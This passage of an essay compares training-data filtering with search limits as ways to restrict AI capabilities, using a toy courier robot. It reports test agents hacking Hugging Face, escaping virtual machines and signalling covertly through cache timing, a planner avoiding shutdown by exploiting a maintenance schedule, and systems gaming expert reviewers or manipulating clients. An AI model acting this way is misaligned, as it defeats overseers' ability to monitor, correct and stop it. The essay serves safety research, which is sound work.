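Training data made from old books can still contain modern text, because modern editors add introductions and footnotes, and libraries add stamps and catalogue entries. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model of nineteenth-century London sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". They used rules to remove such material and made sure that the example answers in later training used words from the old sources, but they say that removing every trace is still difficult. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for another historical model, notes that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so the developers built this one on a stricter base. A subject without clear boundaries is likely to be even harder to exclude than text from after a certain date.

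### Rediscovering what came later

Levine and colleagues also tested whether talkie and smaller models of the same kind could write programs in Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short programs, then asked for new ones and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on web pages, though performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

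In one success, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The rules of Python could have been different, and the model got them from the examples. But it was already well known in 1930 that subtraction undoes addition. So a model can become slightly useful in a withheld domain by combining a few supplied facts with general knowledge, though the result is very limited in a model of this size.

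Rediscovering a scientific theory would be a much harder test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes rediscovery of known breakthroughs as a general test of whether AI can produce transformative science. A model that passed would be bad news for anyone who relies on filtering, because it would have reached a major idea missing from its training data. Failure would be weak evidence of safety, since most useful knowledge takes much less insight to reach than general relativity.

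Work on such models continues, and not only in English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained from scratch on Classical Chinese to study knowledge cutoffs.

Historical models are also weaker in general, which makes their failures hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same design and amount of computing as talkie. Talkie did about as well as this model on basic language and arithmetic but worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half of the overall gap. The researchers suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. When talkie fails to work out a later idea, the cause may therefore be poorly scanned training text, and a model with cleaner data might succeed.

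### Knowledge is easier to test than planning

Nearly all of these results come from questions with short answers or from predicting text, but the argument about reach is about planning. Luo and colleagues tested their model on knowledge of the past, and Rathi and Radford measured how well their models predict medical papers and answer questions. O'Brien and colleagues say that their benchmark tests factual knowledge, and that causing real harm may require other abilities, such as using tools. They also did not train their models to hold conversations or act as agents.

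A model might do badly on a quiz and still plan fairly well, because it can often rank its options without the names, dates and technical terms that make up much of an exam. The opposite can happen too. A model that answers 80% of single questions correctly may rarely complete a plan that depends on 15 facts, because 0.8¹⁵ is only about 0.035. (This assumes that the errors are independent and that the model gets no chance to correct them.)

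Filtering may also affect a model's knowledge of facts differently from its planning habits. Researchers who removed toxic text from training data got mixed results, and some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies. Planning habits are probably more like general tendencies, because text on nearly every subject contains examples of planning.

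Rathi and Radford raise the related problem that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing the medical knowledge their classifier looks for. For example, a long discussion of how to trace a fault in an engine could make a model better at diagnosis, but a filter that searches for medical content would not catch it.

### An experiment that would measure planning

A good test needs a harmless subject in which plans are long and a computer can check them. Beekeeping would do, because a beekeeper decides throughout the year when to feed a colony, divide it and take honey, and early mistakes show up months later. Researchers could score each plan by simulating its effects on a few hives.

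Researchers would train three models from scratch with the same design and amount of text. The first would train on all subjects, the second on text with beekeeping filtered out, and the third on text without an unrelated subject of similar size, such as pottery. The third model would show whether removing even an unrelated subject makes a model worse at planning.

Each model would first take a quiz about bees and then plan for many different goals, some a week ahead and others a year ahead. The goals should vary because, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies, success at a single goal may require very little knowledge. The models would plan under three conditions:

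- with no information except the state of the hives and the goal
- with a sheet that states what each action does but includes no example plans
- with no sheet, but with permission to act in the simulation and observe the results

Suppose the unfiltered model reaches 60% of the goals without the sheet and the filtered model reaches 15%. If both reach about 65% with the sheet, the filtered model lacked only facts and its planning skill carried over from other subjects, which would support the view that search is a general skill. If the filtered model reaches only 35% with the sheet and the unfiltered model reaches 65%, filtering probably also removed practice at planning with bees, or knowledge missing from the sheet. A more complete sheet would help distinguish these two explanations. If the filtered model is allowed to act, the number of actions it needs to catch up would measure how long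 the restriction lasts in use.

The filtered model might also do well without any help, perhaps because it inferred the missing facts. To test this, researchers could build a second simulation in which some rules differ from those of real bees, such as colonies growing faster in cold weather. A model could not infer these invented rules from what it knows about insects, weather or farming. If the filtered model plans much better for real bees than for invented ones of equal difficulty, the difference shows how much it inferred from neighbouring subjects or learned from text that the filter missed. If it does equally well with both, it is probably relying on plans that work under almost any rules.

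The unfiltered model has to plan reasonably well, or there will be no skill for the filter to remove. Even on medical exams, which are much simpler, Rathi and Radford's unfiltered models were too weak to give a useful comparison below 1.8 billion parameters. Planning a beekeeper's year probably takes a considerably larger model, and the experiment requires training three of them.

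## Restricting inputs compared with restricting search

Data filtering and knowledge metering limit what a planner knows. An engineer could instead limit how much it searches, such as by giving a game-playing program fewer simulations per move. The courier's building is small enough to compare the two limits by counting the orders each one still allows.

### A courier that looks three moves ahead

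Suppose the route search has to stop after three moves, so the robot can serve only orders whose goal is at most three rooms from the start. In a row of N rooms, N − 1 pairs of rooms are one move apart, N − 2 are two apart and N − 3 are three apart. Each pair makes two orders, one in each direction, which gives

orders served = 2 × [(N − 1) + (N − 2) + (N − 3)] = 6N − 12

| Rooms in the robot's table | No limit on search | At most three moves |
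|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 56 | 36 |
| 1 to 9 | 72 | 42 |
| 1 to 12 | 132 | 60 |

Someone who wanted to keep the robot out of rooms 9 to 12 could withhold the logs of those rooms, which leaves all 56 orders inside rooms 1 to 8 and no others. Supplying the logs and capping the search instead leaves 60 orders. Because the cap limits how far the robot travels rather than where it goes, it loses 20 of the 56 orders inside rooms 1 to 8 and allows 24 that begin or end in rooms 9 to 12.

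The cap also fails when somebody joins short searches together. A dispatcher who wants a parcel taken from room 1 to room 12 can send the robot to rooms 4, 7, 10 and 12 in turn. Each leg is within the cap, and no order in the building needs more than four legs. A person who chooses the stops is doing the long-range planning and can refuse to do it, but a very short program could choose them too. Engineers could cap the total search for each parcel instead of capping each search, though they would then have to recognise when several orders concern the same parcel.

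A learned shortcut lets the robot get round the cap without a dispatcher. Suppose the robot has a second table, built from past trips, that lists the distance between every pair of rooms it knows. It can then serve all 56 orders in rooms 1 to 8 by looking only one move ahead and picking the neighbour nearest the goal. The long distances were worked out during training, when no cap applied. MuZero's learned policy and value estimates serve a similar purpose, which may be why searching at test time added little in most of the tests by Hamrick and colleagues.

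Withholding the logs does not limit the robot's reach if the robot can collect its own. One walk through the unlogged door at the end of room 8 adds 16 orders to its reach, and if it keeps exploring, it will eventually have logs of all twelve rooms.

### What each limit covers, and how to check it

A limit on inputs applies to a particular subject. If it works, no amount of search will reliably produce good plans in that subject, while search in other subjects can remain unlimited. A limit on search affects every subject at once. It rules out elaborate plans, including harmless ones, but permits short plans, including harmful ones such as deleting a database with a single command.

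When a planner's search is separate code, a limit on search is easier to check than a limit on inputs. For example, an auditor can count MuZero's simulations. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is a limit on how much reasoning it writes before it answers, but that doesn't count any comparison of options inside the network. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, such a limit would have barely reduced GPT-6 Astra's performance, because the model did almost as well with no reasoning as with the maximum, as long as it could keep a record of its earlier play. It still saw the result of every action, so trial and error may have replaced some of the reasoning.

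Checking a limit on inputs means showing that something is absent, both from the training data and from everything the system can reach in use. The second part is hard, as a recent case shows. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to train its most capable models without the live internet after agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents now use stored copies of web pages. OpenAI had other agents test the arrangement, and they escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found a way to signal to one another by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. An auditor who checked every stored page would not have found these signals. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults and added monitoring. Its restriction concerns access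 more than subject matter, but a filter on what a system may read in use depends on the same barriers.

The two restrictions also affect useful work differently. A search cap makes the system worse at long tasks in every subject, as it did for 20 orders in the courier's approved rooms. Withholding a subject makes the system less useful to people who need that subject, and also removes some of its ability in related subjects. The medical filter that Rathi and Radford built slightly lowered scores in biology.

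### How better learners weaken both limits

Suppose a planner has four options at every step and an engineer limits it to comparing 1,024 plans. It can look five steps ahead, because 4⁵ = 1,024. If it later learns to recognise and discard the two worst options at each step, it can look ten steps ahead under the same limit, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a good enough learned policy, the planner may hardly need to search at all.

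Better learners weaken limits on inputs as well, because they need fewer examples and infer more from neighbouring subjects. But they can't remove these limits entirely, because some facts don't follow from anything else the system knows. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that no agent can be sure of doing well at all deep goals without the relevant facts about its environment. Limits on search, however, can lose all their effect, since a system may have done its searching during training or copied the results from somebody else.

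That is the main argument for restricting inputs. It holds only while the model lacks the withheld facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use such facts as soon as someone supplies them.

### Why a planner with a missing model can still do harm

The courier stops when it reaches the end of its table, which makes missing knowledge look safer than it is. Most learned models, however, always make a prediction, and the planner acts on it.

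Suppose a sensor fault put one false entry among the 15 in the courier's table, so that going west from room 1 appeared to lead to room 8. The search finds the shortest route in the table, so it uses the false entry whenever that appears to save moves. This happens in six of the 56 orders, those that go at least five rooms east, such as room 2 to room 7. In each, the robot goes to room 1 and drives into the end wall. Capping the search doesn't help. Each false route takes three moves or fewer, so a capped robot would accept these six orders, which it would otherwise have turned down.

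When errors are scattered over many plans, more search leads the planner to overestimate its chosen plan by more. Suppose every plan is worth zero, but the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.5 on average when it compares 10 plans, 2.5 when it compares 100, and 3.9 when it compares 10,000. Doubling the size of the errors doubles these figures, so an engineer who withholds data but leaves the search unlimited may get a planner that greatly overestimates the plans it chooses.

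A planner can also affect things that its model doesn't represent. The courier's table contains rooms and moves but no people, so the courier can't plan to deceive anyone or to avoid them. If somebody on crutches is standing in room 5, the courier rates the route through that room the same as if it were empty. A chemistry planner with no model of laboratory workers might choose the cheapest synthesis even if it gives off a poisonous gas. People would have to anticipate the danger and write it into the goal.

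A planner can also act against people without having a model of them. Suppose the courier's logs include the time, and a technician switches the robot off for maintenance in room 4 every Friday afternoon. In the logs, a robot in room 4 on a Friday afternoon doesn't move again until Monday. A planner that optimises for quick deliveries will keep the robot out of room 4 on Friday afternoons. It avoids shutdown by using the pattern in the timing, without representing technicians or switches, so removing every document about shutdown from its training data would not have prevented this.

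### Withholding knowledge of people

Some researchers would withhold strategically important subjects from a system, whatever its task. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged more work on building advanced AI that doesn't model people. They used "human model" broadly, for anything that predicts what people approve of or imitates how people think.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its transit network, and experts review the result. If the system knows about transit but not about reviewers, the experts' approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has a model of what experts approve of, its design may appeal to them because the system used that model. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so the teacher learns less from the student's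 score.

An expert audit can become much less reliable if the system has learned what experts like, even when the experts are as careful as before. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the designs a system might propose is good, and that experts approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the system has learned the experts' preferences and 60% of its bad designs win approval, only one approved design in seven is good.

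Avoiding human models doesn't entirely remove the problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a system that searches for approval directly.

They also think that a system's knowledge of people makes accidents worse. If a programming mistake reversed the sign of the system's objective, the result would be less terrible with a system that solves puzzles than with one that knows in detail what people want. A system that can predict people is also close to being able to manipulate them. And if a system both knows and cares about human values, someone could threaten those values to extort concessions from it. They also raise the moral concern that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself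 be able to suffer.

The difficulties they describe are serious, and the largest is that a system without information about people is less useful. A transit network is for people, so a designer needs to know when they travel and how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. And if a system can prove theorems or build materials atom by atom but has no information about what people want, someone still has to use its abilities to produce a good outcome. They don't present their case as decisive, but they conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people, because it's important to do it very well if it's a good idea and best not to do it at all if it's a bad one. A filter that lets through some information about people achieves neither.

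Evan Hubinger's 2020 STEM AI proposal applies the idea to a complete system. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internals to check that it wasn't considering anything else. Breakthroughs in medicine or materials might be valuable enough to make up for everything the system couldn't do. But a system confined to science could still design unconfined AI systems. It would also be little use for AI safety research, which requires thinking about people and what they want from AI. Hubinger worried that it might therefore speed up dangerous technology without helping anyone understand how to control it.

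Neither proposal fits how companies build their leading systems today. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human-made text and video. A language model learns from text that people wrote, largely about one another, so removing people from its data would leave very little.

### Withholding knowledge of oversight

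A narrower proposal is to keep text about people in the training data and remove only text about how developers test and supervise AI. An early version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, argues that to deceive its developers, an AI system would have to know that it is an AI system in training, how that training works, how tests differ from real use, and what behaviour its overseers hope to see. If they also inspect its internal activity, it would need a rough idea of how they do that. The post argues that a system almost certainly could not work all this out from scratch. The crudest remedy it proposes is to drop the main AI safety forums and the machine-learning papers, which by the post's guess would remove about 80% of the relevant text.

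One objection is that a model that has never read safety research would be poor at helping with it, which many researchers hope AI will do. The post suggests training the filtered model first, testing it while it is still ignorant of that research, and teaching a copy about the research only if the model passes. Even the copy would not see the exact tests. Another objection is that a very capable system might infer what was missing. The post replies that this is uncertain and that trying would take little effort. A commenter thought that removing whole sites was too crude and preferred having a language model pick out narrow topics to remove, such as how developers test for deception.

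Researchers have since tried a more targeted filter. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, joined Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover to train language models from scratch with and without text relevant to subverting oversight, such as subversion strategies and the defences against them. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. The two subjects can therefore be separated, which had been in doubt. But this result is about knowledge, and a model that scores badly on questions about monitoring might still avoid a monitor by trial and error, as the courier avoided room 4.

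The amount of such text is growing. O'Brien points out that without filtering, future models will train on discussion of the attack on Hugging Face, including detailed post-mortems. He also says it's unclear how much a misaligned model would gain from them.

Text about AI may affect a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the material about AI. Stories and discussion of misbehaving AI made the models more likely to choose misaligned behaviour when a prompt described them as AI assistants. Extra text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, and the improvement lasted through later training. According to O'Brien, removing almost all discussion of AI helped only modestly, while adding positive examples helped far more, so the team did not make filtering a central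 recommendation. The study used small models and a simple evaluation. It gives developers little reason to filter text to improve a model's inclinations, but it didn't test whether ignorance of oversight limits a model's ability to evade it.

Withholding material about AI failures from a model's training data particularly harms people trying to make AI safe, because they most need help with the subject. A model trained without this material can't advise a government about AI failures. It may also be worse at detecting when it has raised its score on a task without doing the task, since it has no description of that mistake to compare its own behaviour with.

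All these proposals also face a political objection. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that methods for removing dangerous knowledge can remove historical events or political opinions just as easily. It cites a 2024 newspaper report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. A cap on search doesn't distinguish between subjects, so it is useless to a censor and also a poor way to keep a courier out of four particular rooms.

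### Broad knowledge with a narrow task

Drexler's alternative, in his 2019 report, is to restrict a system's task rather than its knowledge. A translation system, for example, has to work out whether the tablets in "take two tablets" are pills or computers, so it does better if it knows something about both medicine and electronics. Withholding either kind of knowledge would make its translations worse and would hardly make it safer, since all it does is translate.

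He disagrees with Kumar and Garrabrant about knowledge of people, because he thinks that models of human approval can improve safety. Part of his answer to the danger of manipulation is to change how developers score advice. If a city scores an advisory system by how well its transit network turns out, the system can raise its score by persuading the city to adopt the plan the system prefers. If the city instead scores the system on how accurately it predicts what would happen if the city adopted each plan, persuasion does not raise its score. The system could then know a great deal about people and still have no reason to use that knowledge to manipulate its clients.

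Giving a system a narrow task doesn't limit what it can do. If the courier knows all twelve rooms and its operator sends it only to the first eight, it serves 56 orders but its reach is still 132. Anyone who gains control of the order form can send it to room 10. A translation model with broad knowledge has similar unused abilities, which a different prompt or further training may bring out. Drexler's report itself warns that AI services could empower people with bad intentions and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

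Task limits also depend on people continuing to set narrow tasks. Drexler expects them to, because strategic decisions are important and rarely urgent, so senior people have good reason to keep making them. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, which describes a 2017 draft, is fairly sceptical of this. A company whose competitors let AI systems run whole projects may be unable to keep up if a person has to approve every stage.

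The boundary of a permitted task can be as hard to draw as the boundary of a subject. O'Brien uses Anthropic's Fable model in his safety research, and its guardrails flag some of his requests for help making large training runs more efficient. The same engineering would help someone build more capable AI, and nothing in the request shows which purpose it serves. He can use another model, Opus, instead, but says he doesn't yet have a good sense of how much difference that makes.

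### Using the limits together

Each limit makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. The courier's walk into room 9 raises its reach by 16 orders without a cap on search, but by only 6 with a cap of three moves, which gives operators more time to notice that the robot is exploring. A cap also reduces the number of plans that a planner compares, so errors caused by missing data can mislead it less. Withholding the logs of rooms 9 to 12, in turn, stops a dispatcher from chaining short trips into those rooms, at least until the robot has explored.

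Unless one of them is perfect, a training-data filter and a monitor on what an agent reads can stop more harmful attempts together than either can alone. One objection is that an agent with web search can read about a subject withheld from its training data, so the filter achieves little without a monitor, and developers with a reliable enough monitor might not need the filter. But if a filter stops 90% of harmful attempts and a monitor stops 90% of those that remain, only 1% get through. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attempt clever enough to get past one measure may be unusually likely to get past the other.

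The best balance between restricting inputs and restricting search depends on the system. A specialist that designs circuits or proves theorems needs a lot of search and little knowledge of the world, so developers can restrict its inputs heavily and let it search freely. They can decide whether a document belongs in its data by asking, for example, whether a circuit designer would need it. The remaining danger comes mainly from what people do with its designs and from effects that its model omits. A separate reviewer with broader knowledge can check for both.

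A general assistant is useful because it knows about nearly everything, and it would lose most of its value if its developer withheld people, AI and all of chemistry from its training data. Filtering that data is practical only for small specialist subjects that few users need. Developers could offer those subjects in a second version of the model, trained further on the withheld text and available only to registered users such as biologists. For everything else, they have to limit how long the assistant acts before a person reviews its work, which tools it may use and what it remembers between tasks. These limits work like the courier's three-move cap, so they have to apply to a whole project, including any copies of the assistant that share the work. Otherwise a user can divide a long plan into short ones.

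Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the software around it, and can remove a search cap, a task restriction or a monitor in minutes. The only remaining limit is what the model never learned, and further training gradually removes that too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow this down by filtering medical text from the training data and periodically interrupting ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical papers, their billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much further training on such papers as a model trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved with model size.
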